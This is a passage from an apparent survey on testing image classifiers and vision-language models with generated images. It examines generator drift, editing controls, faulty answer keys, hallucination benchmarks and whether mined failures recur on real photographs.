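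These frequencies can change when a tester switches to a faster version of a generator, which is tempting when a search needs millions of images. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 fast generators with the slower ones they are meant to replace. The prompts covered 48 objects and left details such as color open. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 images with each model, and a vision-language model named the main color. They measured the difference between two generators $S$ and $T$ by the total variation distance,

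$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\hat{p}_S(a)-\hat{p}_T(a)|,$$

which is the share of images that would have to change color for the two distributions to match. After a correction for chance differences, the average distance ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL, Turbo and DMD2, produced fewer gray objects and more in warm colors, while the fast version of FLUX shifted the other way. Backgrounds changed less than colors.

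The distance limits how much such a shift can distort a test. If the error rate for each color stays the same, the overall rate can change by at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest of those rates. The distance for Turbo was 0.254, so if a classifier's error rate varies by 10 points between colors, switching to Turbo could change the overall rate by up to about 2.5 points. That is small compared with a failure rate of 40%, but it is more than twice as large as any rate below 1%.

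Naming the color in the prompt reduced the shift by 74% to 90% in the five cases that Yin and colleagues tested. A tester can also label the attribute in each image and recalculate the overall rate with realistic frequencies, if these are known. Changes in five standard scores for image quality, prompt match and diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in color shift between objects, so ordinary quality checks are little help in detecting it. The study compares generators with one another, so it does not show which of them is closer to photographs.

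### Generated images that are too easy

Drift can also hide failures. The table compares the failure rates that Wiles and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 on Imagen's plain-prompt images and on ImageNet test photographs.

| Label | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

The gap between the failure rates for photographs and generated images is probably smaller than it looks. Wiles and colleagues used their lenient top-three rule for the generated images but do not state whether they applied it to the photographs. If they instead counted every wrong top label on a photograph as a failure, a Persian cat labeled as another kind of cat would be a failure in a photograph but not in a generated image. Some photographs are also mislabeled, which raises their apparent failure rate.

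Adamkiewicz and colleagues provide broader evidence that generated images are easy to classify. They used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training images for 200 ImageNet classes, then tested the resulting classifiers on photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data. A classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, recognized 45.5% of the photographs, while one trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, recognized 9.9%. Yet the second classifier recognized 97.9% of new images from Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image's classes are easy to tell apart, but its images show only a few of the ways the objects appear in photographs.

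The researchers measured this narrowing by *coverage* and *density*. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image close to them in a vision model's vector space. Density measures how tightly generated images cluster around the real ones. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage. Newer generators often placed the object in the center, in front of a plain or blurred background. Such images became increasingly easy for classifiers trained on photographs to recognize.

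Newer generators follow prompts better and so make fewer content errors, but with a plain prompt their images may vary too little to expose a weakness in the vision model being tested. In one study, using descriptions of real photographs as prompts raised coverage considerably but hardly improved fine texture. A tester can therefore vary the background, viewpoint and lighting in the prompts instead of generating many images from a single prompt. The study covers only openly available generators and mainly concerns training, so it does not show how many failures a given test would miss.

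### Starting from a photograph

Editing a photograph limits drift because most of the picture can stay unchanged. In LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues first use a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe the photograph. A language model, trained on about 600 examples of such edits, then changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture. For example, "huskies pulling a dog sled" can become "schnauzers pulling a dog sled". If a classifier no longer recognizes the sled in the edited photograph, it was probably relying on the breed of dog.

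Stable Diffusion must now draw the new caption while changing as little as possible. LANCE first runs the diffusion process backward to find noise from which the generator should be able to rebuild the photograph. In practice, the rebuilt image would drift away from the original. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them to follow the caption more closely. This exaggeration also magnifies small errors. LANCE therefore adjusts the vector of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_k$, at every step $k$:

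$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\; \lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the state recorded on the way backward, $\hat{z}_k$ is the current state, $c$ is the caption, and $S_{k-1}$ performs one denoising step. The adjustment, called *null-text inversion*, keeps the process close to the recorded path.

LANCE then generates the image again with the edited caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses the original's attention maps for some of the generation steps. These maps record how regions of the picture relate to the words and to one another. Reusing them for many steps keeps the image close to the photograph but can block large edits, such as a new background, so LANCE tries several settings and checks the results with CLIP.

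Some unintended changes remain, because the generator still determines how the new words are depicted. When an edit turned a woman into a lifeguard, it also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Any drop in accuracy on such images could come from several changes at once.

An unwanted change can also hide a failure. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube inserted into the chest. A classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the air. To test this, Pérez-García and colleagues remove the air from an X-ray and leave the drain in place. If the classifier still reports a pneumothorax, it was relying on the drain. But a generator trained on such X-rays has learned that the two go together and may remove both. The classifier then correctly reports no pneumothorax, and the test misses its reliance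 on the drain.

RadEdit avoids this with two masks. The prompt affects only the area inside the *edit* mask, and after every denoising step the program restores the original content inside the *keep* mask, which covers the drain. The generator can adjust the rest of the image without guidance from the prompt, which helps prevent a visible seam. But someone must know in advance what to protect, and the method works poorly if the air and the drain overlap.

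### Rebuilding the image without an edit

A *reconstruction control* checks whether the image processing itself causes failures. The tester passes real photographs through the generator without asking for any change, then compares the tested model's accuracy on the originals and the reconstructions. Prabhu and colleagues did this for LANCE and also tried a cruder editor that replaces a random word in the caption. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

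| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Reconstructions | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word changes | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Reconstruction hardly affected any of the models, so encoding and decoding alone cannot explain the losses on LANCE's edits. But null-text inversion is designed to reproduce the original image, so this test could miss artifacts that appear only in the new content an edit adds.

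The random edits help answer this question because they also make the generator draw something new. The ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them, compared with 5.8 on LANCE's edits, so its loss on LANCE's edits seems to come mainly from what LANCE changes. CLIP lost 6.1 points on the random edits and 8.0 on LANCE's, so most of its loss could come from editing in general. Random words may also change a picture's meaning in ways that affect CLIP, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

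Li and colleagues ran a similar control for ImageNet-E by adding noise to the photographs and removing it again without steering the background. Fourteen standard classifiers lost between 0.69 and 2.11 points. Li and colleagues call this negligible compared with the effects of their edits, which is fair for the larger effects. The ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points in the control and 13.35 with complex backgrounds. But it lost only 2.71 points when the edit enlarged the animal to fill the frame, so adding and removing noise might account for much of that loss. The comparison is not exact, because the size edits used fewer denoising steps than the control.

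CLIP, classifying images without further training, lost 4.88 points on the same control, about a third of what it lost on complex backgrounds. In the LANCE experiment, it lost only 0.4 points from reconstruction. A good result for one editor or tested model therefore doesn't establish that another will do well, so a tester has to repeat the control for each combination.

The control is also less informative about images generated from text alone. Xu and colleagues point out that a reconstruction starts by encoding a real image, whereas ordinary generation starts from noise. The reconstruction therefore inherits the photograph's layout, lighting and colors. It can reveal damage from the decoder, but not the centered objects and plain backgrounds that a generator produces without a photograph to start from.

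### Comparing with a plain prompt

A search that starts from text has no photograph to rebuild as a control, so the usual control is a set of images generated from the plain prompt. These images come from the same decoder as the search's images and share much of their style.

In the plate example, this control would have kept the tester from blaming the grass. Stable Diffusion draws empty plates even without grass in the prompt, so accuracy would have been very low for both prompts. But the control would also have hidden the real effect of grass. If the classifier recognizes only about 6% of plates from the plain prompt, its accuracy cannot fall by 15 points. A useful baseline needs images that the tested model usually classifies correctly.

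A plain prompt tends to produce a narrow set of easy images, and almost any extra detail may make the set more varied and therefore harder. Adding "the background is green" to the prompt for a Persian cat raised the ResNet-50's failure rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. Wiles and colleagues observed that the classifier confused the cat with wild animals more often when the cat was outdoors, which suggests that the model relies on the background. But the cats may also have had less typical poses or lighting than those in the plain-prompt images. A tester could check whether other details of similar length, such as a blue or gray background, raise the failure rate as much.

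### Measuring the distance from photographs

Researchers often compare whole sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pretrained network, Inception, turns each image into a vector, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in a real set $r$ and a generated set $g$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

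A lower value means the sets are more alike. The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, uses the same network but compares the vectors with a similarity function, without assuming that a mean and covariance describe them well. KID also avoids FID's tendency to be too high for small samples.

Wiles and colleagues used both to compare two sets of generated failures with ImageNet's test photographs. One set came from a ResNet-50's failures and the other from a vision transformer's. For reference, they included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers also fail on.

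| Images compared with ImageNet's test set | FID | KID |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet training photographs | 2.3 | 0.0003 |
| Generated failures of the ResNet-50 | 48.3 | 0.0305 |
| Generated failures of the vision transformer | 53.9 | 0.0330 |
| ImageNet-A | 56.6 | 0.0460 |

By both measures, the generated failures are closer to the test set than ImageNet-A is. They are therefore probably not very different from ImageNet as a whole, but this doesn't show that they look like photographs. ImageNet-A contains only photographs and still has the largest distance, so the measures must also reflect something other than whether an image is a photograph. One likely factor is the choice of subjects. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of the 1,000 labels, and the researchers used its captions as prompts for the generated sets.

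Distance measures are more useful for comparing two ways of making the same edit. When Li and colleagues changed the size of an animal by cutting it out and pasting it back, the FID was 50.64. Blending it in with a diffusion model reduced the FID to 32.59, so the blended images were closer to the originals. But a low average distance cannot show that the image behind a particular failure is free of artifacts, because a few images with adversarial texture would barely change the FID of a set of thousands.

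### Repeating the test with another generator

A different generator may have a different decoder, style and set of default colors, so a failure that disappears when the generator changes may have depended on a quirk of the first one. The table gives the full counts from the fly and crayfish tests that Wiles and colleagues repeated with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

| Images out of 30 | Plain prompt | With flower or net |
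|---|---:|---:|
| DALL·E 2, fly: correct | 18 | 14 |
| DALL·E 2, fly: labeled "bee" | 0 | 9 |
| DALL·E 2, crayfish: correct or a close relative | 29 | 21 |
| DALL·E 2, crayfish: labeled "chainlink fence" | 0 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion, fly: failures | 1 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion, crayfish: failures | 4 | 16 |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but two are weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a difference as large as 0 to 9 or 4 to 16 only about once in 500 tries. It would produce one as large as 0 to 4 about once in nine tries, and a change from 1 to 2 is almost no evidence. The tests therefore support the fly result with DALL·E 2 and the crayfish result with Stable Diffusion, but the other two results are less certain.

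The size of the effect differed between the two generators. The classifier labeled 30% of DALL·E 2's flies on flowers as bees, compared with 0.58% of Imagen's when Wiles and colleagues counted only the top label. Even allowing for the small sample, the rates differ by a factor of at least 25. DALL·E 2 may have drawn some actual bees, or its flies may have been harder to recognize. The classifier recognized only 18 of 30 flies from DALL·E 2's plain prompt, which gives the second explanation some support. A second generator can support the claim that flowers make the mistake more common, but neither generator's rate is a reliable estimate for photographs.

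Different generators can also share a fault. The three decoders that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, damaged fine detail by almost the same amount. Xu and colleagues could detect images from more than 90 generators with a single score, so these images must have something in common that photographs mostly lack. If a classifier reacts to that trait, its failure will recur across generators but not in photographs.

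## Does the problem change when the tested model answers questions about images?

In a classifier test, the generator only has to draw the labeled object correctly. Questions for a vision-language model can be about any detail of the picture, such as how many apples are on a table or what a sign says, so the expected answer can be wrong in more ways.

### From a description to an answer key

*AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) automates every step of such a test. An examiner, one of three vision-language models, writes descriptions of scenes that test a chosen ability, such as spatial understanding. The image generator Flux 1.1 Pro draws each scene. The pipeline then checks the picture with simple questions based on the description, such as whether it shows a wooden chair. A picture of an easy scene has to pass every question. For medium and hard scenes, 80% is enough, and the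 pipeline keeps a list of the errors. An examiner then writes the test question from the description and this list, without seeing the picture.

Suppose the description is "five red apples and two pears on a kitchen table" and the question is "How many apples are there?" The expected answer is five, but it can be wrong in several ways:

- The generator draws four apples. A model that counts correctly fails the test, and one that guesses "five" passes.
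- The generator draws five apples but hides most of one behind a pear, so people disagree about the number.
- The generator adds something that the description doesn't mention, such as a bowl of apples on a shelf.
- The checking model miscounts. It may accept a faulty picture, or report an error in a good one and lead the question writer to change a correct answer.
- The question writer asks about something that the description leaves open, such as how large the apples are.
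- In a multiple-choice question, one of the supposedly wrong options is also true.

One of Bao and colleagues' examples seems to have no definite answer. The description mentions a colossal blue whale near a small sailboat, and the question is how many times longer the whale is. The options include two to three, three to four, and four to five. Bao and colleagues count Claude 3 Haiku's answer, four to five, as a reasoning error. But the description gives no lengths, so the expected answer was probably a guess.

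The pipeline may also accidentally create "wrong" options that are true. To make the wrong options more tempting, it tells an examiner that the correct option is wrong, asks for the right answer, and adds the reply to the wrong options. This makes it harder to guess the answer without the picture, which GPT-4o had done for about 60% of the hard questions. However, the examiner will sometimes find another answer that is also correct.

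Other answer keys depend on what a scene normally contains. For *PhD*, a benchmark by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), ChatGPT wrote scenes that defy common sense, each with one question that should get a "yes" and one that should get a "no". For books in a swimming pool, the "no" question is whether there is water in the pool. An image generator could follow the description perfectly and draw the books floating in water, which would make "no" wrong. For a bicycle with square wheels, the published examples give the same question for both answers, probably a misprint. People checked much of the pipeline's output, so they may have removed such questions from the final set, which has 750 of these images.

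### Why details are riskier than labels

Test questions are often about what image generators get wrong. Counts and spatial relations are among the generators' weakest points, and *FineGRAIN* (2025), which catalogs text-to-image models' errors, also lists written text and social interactions.

A generated image can look excellent and still be unsuitable for the question it is meant to test. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 800 generated images that tests whether insistent prompts make a model invent things. One task needs a badge with an illegible name. If the generator draws a sharp, realistic badge with a legible name, the test would count a model's correct reading of it as a hallucination. The benchmark therefore checks image quality first, then uses two yes-or-no questions to check whether the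 image meets the task's requirements.

The share of mined failures that are true failures can depend heavily on the question. Suppose a generator draws apples in 99% of its pictures but the right number of them in only 80%. Suppose also that the tested model errs on 5% of the pictures that match the answer key and disagrees with the key on 90% of the others. Then about 85% of the mined failures are true failures if the test asks what fruit the picture shows, but only about 18% are if it asks how many there are.

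### What people find when they check

People reject a large share of unscreened generated images when the images have to show specific details. *ICAT* (2026) tests models that predict physical danger, using starting images that must show particular safety-critical features. People rejected 520 of the 1,429 images generated (36%). *VisionFoundry* (2026) generates pictures with questions and answers to train vision-language models, and 31 of the 140 pictures in one audited run (22%) were wrong. Neither source tests question answering, but both need pictures with the right details, as such tests do.

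*VisionFoundry*'s automatic filter removed 30 of the 31 wrong pictures and 10 good ones, leaving 100 pictures, one of which was wrong. For a model with a 5% error rate, and again 90% disagreement on wrong pictures, this filter would raise the share of apparent failures that were real from about 16% to 85%. This assumes the 10 good pictures it removed were no harder for the tested model than the other good ones. The filter's miss rate could also be as high as 16%, since it was tested on only 31 wrong pictures.

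Bao and colleagues had five people judge whether each question and answer fit the picture, and went with the majority. The judges accepted 95.2% of the easy samples, 88.1% of the medium ones and 84.6% of the hard ones, even though all the pictures had already passed the automatic check. The answer key is therefore less accurate for harder scenes, which makes difficulty seem to affect the tested models more than it does.

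Faulty answer keys exaggerate the drop in accuracy from easy to hard questions only modestly here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, got 67.9% of the easy questions right and 37.6% of the hard ones. If it never matched a faulty key, its accuracy on the questions with sound keys was 71.4% and 44.5%. The drop shrinks from about 30 points to 27, so most of it is real. But faulty keys could account for up to a quarter of the model's failures on hard questions.

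In *AutoHallusion*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) build pictures that contradict a model's expectations. They start from a generated scene or a photograph, such as an office, and paste in an unexpected object, such as a cooking pot. They may also insert one of two objects that usually occur together and ask about the other, or erase an object that the scene suggests. They take the expected answer from the intended edit and warn that it may be wrong if the edit failed. Pasting in a cutout ensures that the object is there, but the picture looks obviously edited. They inspected the cases in which a model had apparently hallucinated and found that the pipeline had evaluated 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly.

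Wu and colleagues report a 97.7% success rate in making models hallucinate on generated scenes. This is not the share of questions that models get wrong, because the pipeline asks several questions about each picture. On the benchmark they assembled from these cases, GPT-4V Turbo answered 66% of the questions correctly. Asking more questions also makes it more likely that an error in the answer key will produce a failure. If 5% of the expected answers are wrong, independently of one another, 23% of pictures with five questions have at least one wrong expected answer.

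### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Wu and colleagues also use a test that needs no answer key. In one of their examples, GPT-4V found no smartphone in a picture. When the question mentioned a person in the picture, the model said the person seemed to be holding a smartphone. These answers contradict each other, so one must be wrong whatever the picture shows.

GPT-4V Turbo gave such conflicting answers in 92.5% of cases involving unexpected objects in generated scenes, while comparing its answers with the key revealed a hallucination in 80%. Faulty keys therefore cannot explain most of these results. The conflict test misses mistakes that a model makes consistently, and it doesn't show which answer was wrong. A blurred object that might be a phone could also cause conflicting answers, and the generator would then be part of the cause.

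*VLTest* looks for failures that occur only when both the image and the question change. It first tests the edited image with the original question and the original image with the reworded question, then combines the two changes. If the tested model can still answer the original question from the edited image, the edit probably hasn't removed what the answer depends on. A second vision-language model must also confirm that the expected answer still holds. The method found 91 to 197 joint failures per 1,000 combined tests. When the tested model fails on an edited image alone, the method has no such comparison to rule out a bad edit and relies more on the second model.

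### Do models answer worse because an image is generated?

A faithful generated image could still cause mistakes that a photograph would not. To test this, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, generated a counterpart to each photograph in two existing tests. GPT-4V described the photograph, GPT-3.5 corrected and shortened the description, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew several versions. Software then discarded versions with missing or extra objects and chose those most similar to the photograph and its annotations. The tested models answered the same questions about both images.

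In the first test, POPE, models answer questions about whether particular objects are present in 500 images. All five models were 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on the generated images. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated images make models hallucinate more, even when their content matches that of real images.

The published figures allow another explanation. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. If $A$ is a model's accuracy and $Y$ the share of questions to which it answers "yes", then

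$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{present}) = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{absent}) = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The table applies this to the two most accurate models, on the questions whose absent objects were a random choice.

| Share of "yes" answers | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5, object present | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, object absent | 11.2% | 10.8% |
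| Qwen-VL, object present | 74.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen-VL, object absent | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The models hardly ever hallucinated more objects in the generated images. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from answers that an object was absent, which is what would happen if the generator had left the object out or drawn it badly. Software had checked the images for this, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an early generator, and even its successor often failed on simple prompts.

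The second test, AMBER, includes open-ended image descriptions, and the same doubt applies to them. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned fewer of the annotated objects in the generated images (43.6%, down from 50.8%) and more objects that were not in the annotations. The annotations describe the original photographs, so mentioning an object that the generator added would count as a hallucination.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that the tested models contribute to the gap between photographs and generated images. They compared two versions of LLaVA that differ in the component that passes image vectors to the language model. The gap was 4.35 points in the version where this component has several layers and 6.41 points in the version where it has one. Generator errors should affect both versions about equally. But the two versions also use different language models, which could explain why their gaps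 differ.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of generator matters more than whether an image is generated. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tests knowledge of everyday life in different cultures. For 100 cultural facts, it compared images from two generators with real pictures that people found on the web. Models scored 1.7 points lower on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than on the real pictures, and more than 21 points lower on images from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The older generator probably drew many of the cultural details wrongly or unclearly. A tester who used only that generator could have blamed the tested models for most of the 21-point drop.

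Four of the five models on Wu and colleagues' benchmark did better on edited generated scenes than on edited photographs, by up to 5.6 points, so these results don't show a general penalty for generated images either. The two sets contained different scenes, which makes this weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

### Images that are meant to be unreal

Some tests use images that no camera could take, such as a dog with five legs or Lin and colleagues' black banana, to check whether a model's answers depend on the picture. These images are meant to differ from ordinary photographs, so distribution drift is not a fault here. The dog picture only has to show five legs clearly enough for people to count them.

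In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions, each with one picture that fits the usual answer and two that contradict it, such as a soccer ball in the shape of a ring. They sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get a matching picture. People correctly answered 98.3% of the questions about the unusual pictures, while GPT-4o correctly answered 66.2%. Without any picture, GPT-4o got none of these questions right.

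Many of the pictures looked like cartoons, so Luo and colleagues had a newer generator redraw 45 items more realistically. The four models they tested did 1.1 to 4.4 points worse on the realistic versions. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the cartoonish style caused the failures.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw familiar animals and then add a leg to each. They began with 100 animals and, after checking the images by hand, kept one good image for each of 91. They may have rejected much more than 9% of the individual images. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted the legs correctly in only 2.1% of cases, but made no mistakes on unaltered images of familiar subjects.

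Human checks are especially important in these tests because a generator's error can make a correct answer look like the failure the tester expects. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, the generator often drew the usual four. A model that counts those rings and answers "four" is right, but the test would record that it ignored the picture and relied on memory.

Vo and colleagues avoided this problem for flags and game boards by drawing the images with code. The program adds or removes exactly one star, stripe, row or column, so the correct count is known. The models still got only 9.3% of the flag questions and 2.3% of the game board questions right. Those failures cannot be generator errors, which makes it more plausible that the failures on five-legged animals are real too.

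*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models and a newer generator, Google's Nano Banana. Its 554 image pairs each have one normal image and one with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People checked every pair, and the generator redrew those that failed. Twenty-five other people then answered each question after seeing the image for a few seconds. Their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones.

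The 16 tested models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B scored highest (64.6%). When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the normal count 77% of the time. They did so more often when the generator had removed a part than when it had added one.

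The main test ran without step-by-step reasoning. Turning it on for four models raised their accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. Stronger models have come out since, and they may score higher.

The human results also put a lower limit on the share of true failures. If people agree with the key on a share $h$ of the images, at most about $1-h$ of the expected answers are wrong, provided that people don't make the same mistakes as the key. For a tested model with failure rate $F$, the share of true failures $T$ then satisfies

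$$T \geq 1 - \frac{1-h}{F}.$$

With $h = 97.5\%$, as in *CounterCount*, the limit depends on the model's accuracy as follows.

| Accuracy on altered images | Minimum share of true failures |
|---:|---:|
| 49.5% (average of the 16 models) | 95% |
| 64.6% (best of the 16) | 93% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 97.5% | 0% |

People also missed 1.1% of the normal images, so some of the 2.5% must be human mistakes, and the actual shares are probably higher. Nearly all the failures that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded are therefore real model errors, but the same images would be a much less reliable test for a model with 95% accuracy.

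Without human screening, the limit is far lower. If 22% of the images were wrong, as in *VisionFoundry*'s run before filtering, the limit would be 56% for the average model and 37% for the best one.

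## Do mined failures recur on real photographs?

Checking a generated image can show that the tested model made a mistake on it, but only testing on photographs can show whether the model makes the same mistake there. Wiles and colleagues ran this test for two of their findings. They searched Google Images for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and collected 30 images per query that contained the animal. The ResNet-50 classified two of the 30 flies on flowers as bees, and none of the 30 plain flies. It classified four of the 30 crayfish in nets as a chainlink fence, and none of the 30 plain crayfish.

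Neither result is convincing alone. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 and 2 about half the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.49), and one as uneven as 0 and 4 about one time in nine (p = 0.11). Together they are better evidence, because all six mistakes fell on the side predicted from the generated images, and chance would put all six on one side only about 3% of the time.

Two mistakes in 30 photographs is a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 22%. The rate on Imagen's images of flies on flowers was 0.72%, and at that rate about one in 50 samples of 30 would contain two or more mistakes. The mistake may therefore be more common on photographs than on Imagen's images, which would fit the evidence that Imagen generates easy examples. But flies that visit flowers often look like bees, so the two apparent mistakes could also be photographs of bees that the search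 wrongly returned.

### The larger test

Wiles and colleagues then repeated the test for 36 other pairs of a true label and a wrong one. For each prompt, they automatically downloaded the first 100 images from the search and ran five ResNet-50s on them. For six pairs, the networks gave the wrong label more often when the query included the description. The table shows the rates for four of these pairs, with and without the description.

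| Mistake | Added description | Imagen's images | Images from the search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Robin taken for hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon taken for agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse taken for submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter taken for candle | With a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

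The other two were scorpions on a person's hand mistaken for crayfish and jeeps parked in snow mistaken for snowplows. They started from 0.21% and 5.84%, respectively.

In all six pairs, the change went in the same direction on the search results as on Imagen's images, but its size differed. Flying made the robin mistake about 2,300 times as common on Imagen's images and nine times as common on the search results. The lighter is the most suspicious case, because the rate with a flame was 41.67% on Imagen's images and 2.63% on the search results. Most of the generated failures may therefore have come from pictures that really contained a candle. The Imagen rates come from one ResNet-50 and the search-result rates are averages over five, but a difference between networks is unlikely to explain a 16-fold gap.

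The rates for the search results are given with their standard deviation across the five networks, such as 10.31% ± 3.85 for flying robins. All five networks saw the same images, so this doesn't measure how much the rate would change with another 100 photographs. If a single network mistook 10 of 100 flying robins, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 17%. Comparing that with one mistake in 100 plain robins gives a p-value of about 0.01. For the chameleon, comparing two mistakes with four would give about 0.68.

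Some of the baseline rates are based on very few mistakes. The scorpion's 0.21%, with a spread of 0.46, would result from one network making a single mistake on about 95 images and the other four making none. The fact that all six rates moved in the same direction is therefore better evidence than any one pair. If the descriptions had no effect, this would happen about 3% of the time.

### Thirty pairs with no mistakes

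In the remaining 30 pairs, no network gave any image the wrong label in question, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest there were too few images for the mistake to appear. They see this as an advantage of generated images, which are not limited to what a search engine can find.

That explanation works for 18 of the pairs. Their rates on Imagen's images were below 3%, and a mistake with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 photographs. In the other 12 pairs, Imagen's rate was above 3%, and a mistake that common has less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 photographs. These pairs include envelopes with a red dot mistaken for ping-pong balls (75%) and white feather boas mistaken for Maltese dogs (41.67%). If these two rates held for the images from the search, each mistake would almost certainly appear at least once in 100 images.

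These zeros have two likely explanations. Imagen may have drawn ping-pong balls and dogs, as the high failure rates already suggested. Or the search engine may have returned ordinary envelopes without a red dot, so the description was never tested. Search engines favor typical, popular images, and Wiles and colleagues limited each download to 100 results because later ones are less likely to match the query. Someone would have to look at both sets of images to tell which explanation is right.

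A null result can therefore mean that the model doesn't have the weakness, that the sample was too small, or that the photographs didn't fit the description. A tester can rule out the second possibility by calculating how large a sample the test needs, and the third by checking the photographs against the description.

### How many photographs a test needs

If a mistake has a true rate $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ photographs is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

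$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The table applies this to five of the mistakes found with Imagen, on the assumption that they are as common on photographs.

| Mistake | Rate on Imagen's images | Photographs needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flying robin taken for hummingbird | 7.35% | 40 |
| Crayfish in net taken for chainlink fence | 1.73% | 172 |
| Fly on flower taken for bee | 0.72% | 415 |
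| Scorpion on hand taken for crayfish | 0.13% | about 2,300 |
| Persian cat, green background, taken for snow leopard | 0.0032% | about 94,000 |

The same formula limits what a null result can rule out. If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ suitable photographs, its true error rate is probably below $3/n$, which is about 10% for 30 photographs.

One mistake on a photograph that matches a description doesn't show that the description matters, because mistakes might be just as common on photographs that don't match it. If the control group has no mistakes, the matching group needs at least six for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. At a mistake rate of 0.72% for flies on flowers, an 80% chance of finding at least six takes about 1,100 photographs, plus the same number of photographs of flies without flowers. Running more networks on the same photographs doesn't reduce this number, because an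 unusual photograph can cause mistakes in all of them.

The photographs also need correct labels. If one in 140 supposed flies on flowers is a bee, a classifier that never confuses the two will appear to mistake flies for bees 0.7% of the time. In large tests of rare mistakes, people therefore need to check photographs the same way they check generated images, at least the photographs that the model gets "wrong".

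### An orange minivan in the snow

Photographs are hardest to find for the rare combinations that PromptAttack was built to explore. Using it, Metzen and colleagues found that some classifiers mistake a small orange minivan for a snowplow when it is shown from behind, in front of a snowy forest. They suggest this happens because snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and more often have snowy forests behind them, while a rear view hides the plow that would otherwise distinguish the two. Changing only one of these attributes didn't mislead a vision transformer, but when all of them were changed, it classified 300 of 1,000 generated minivans as snowplows.

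VGG16, an older network, mistook 25% of the generated minivans for snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1%. Metzen and colleagues reasonably treat the 1% figure as evidence that the images do show minivans, since a good classifier recognized them.

They then searched LAION-5B for images that matched the description, removed unsuitable ones by hand and kept 16. VGG16 misclassified eight of these as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B misclassified six. The failure therefore recurred on real photographs, but without the large difference between the classifiers seen on the generated images. ConvNeXt-B's failure rate rose from 1% on the generated images to 38% on the real ones, where the lower end of the 95% interval is 15%. Someone who had chosen ConvNeXt-B because of its result on the generated images would have been too confident in it.

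The sample is small, and the search may have favored hard cases. It used CLIP's vector space to rank images by their similarity to the description, and the orange vehicles that best match a snowy scene may be those that look most like snowplows. The 16 images also aren't enough to measure how much the described features raise the error rate, because that requires a comparison with ordinary minivans.

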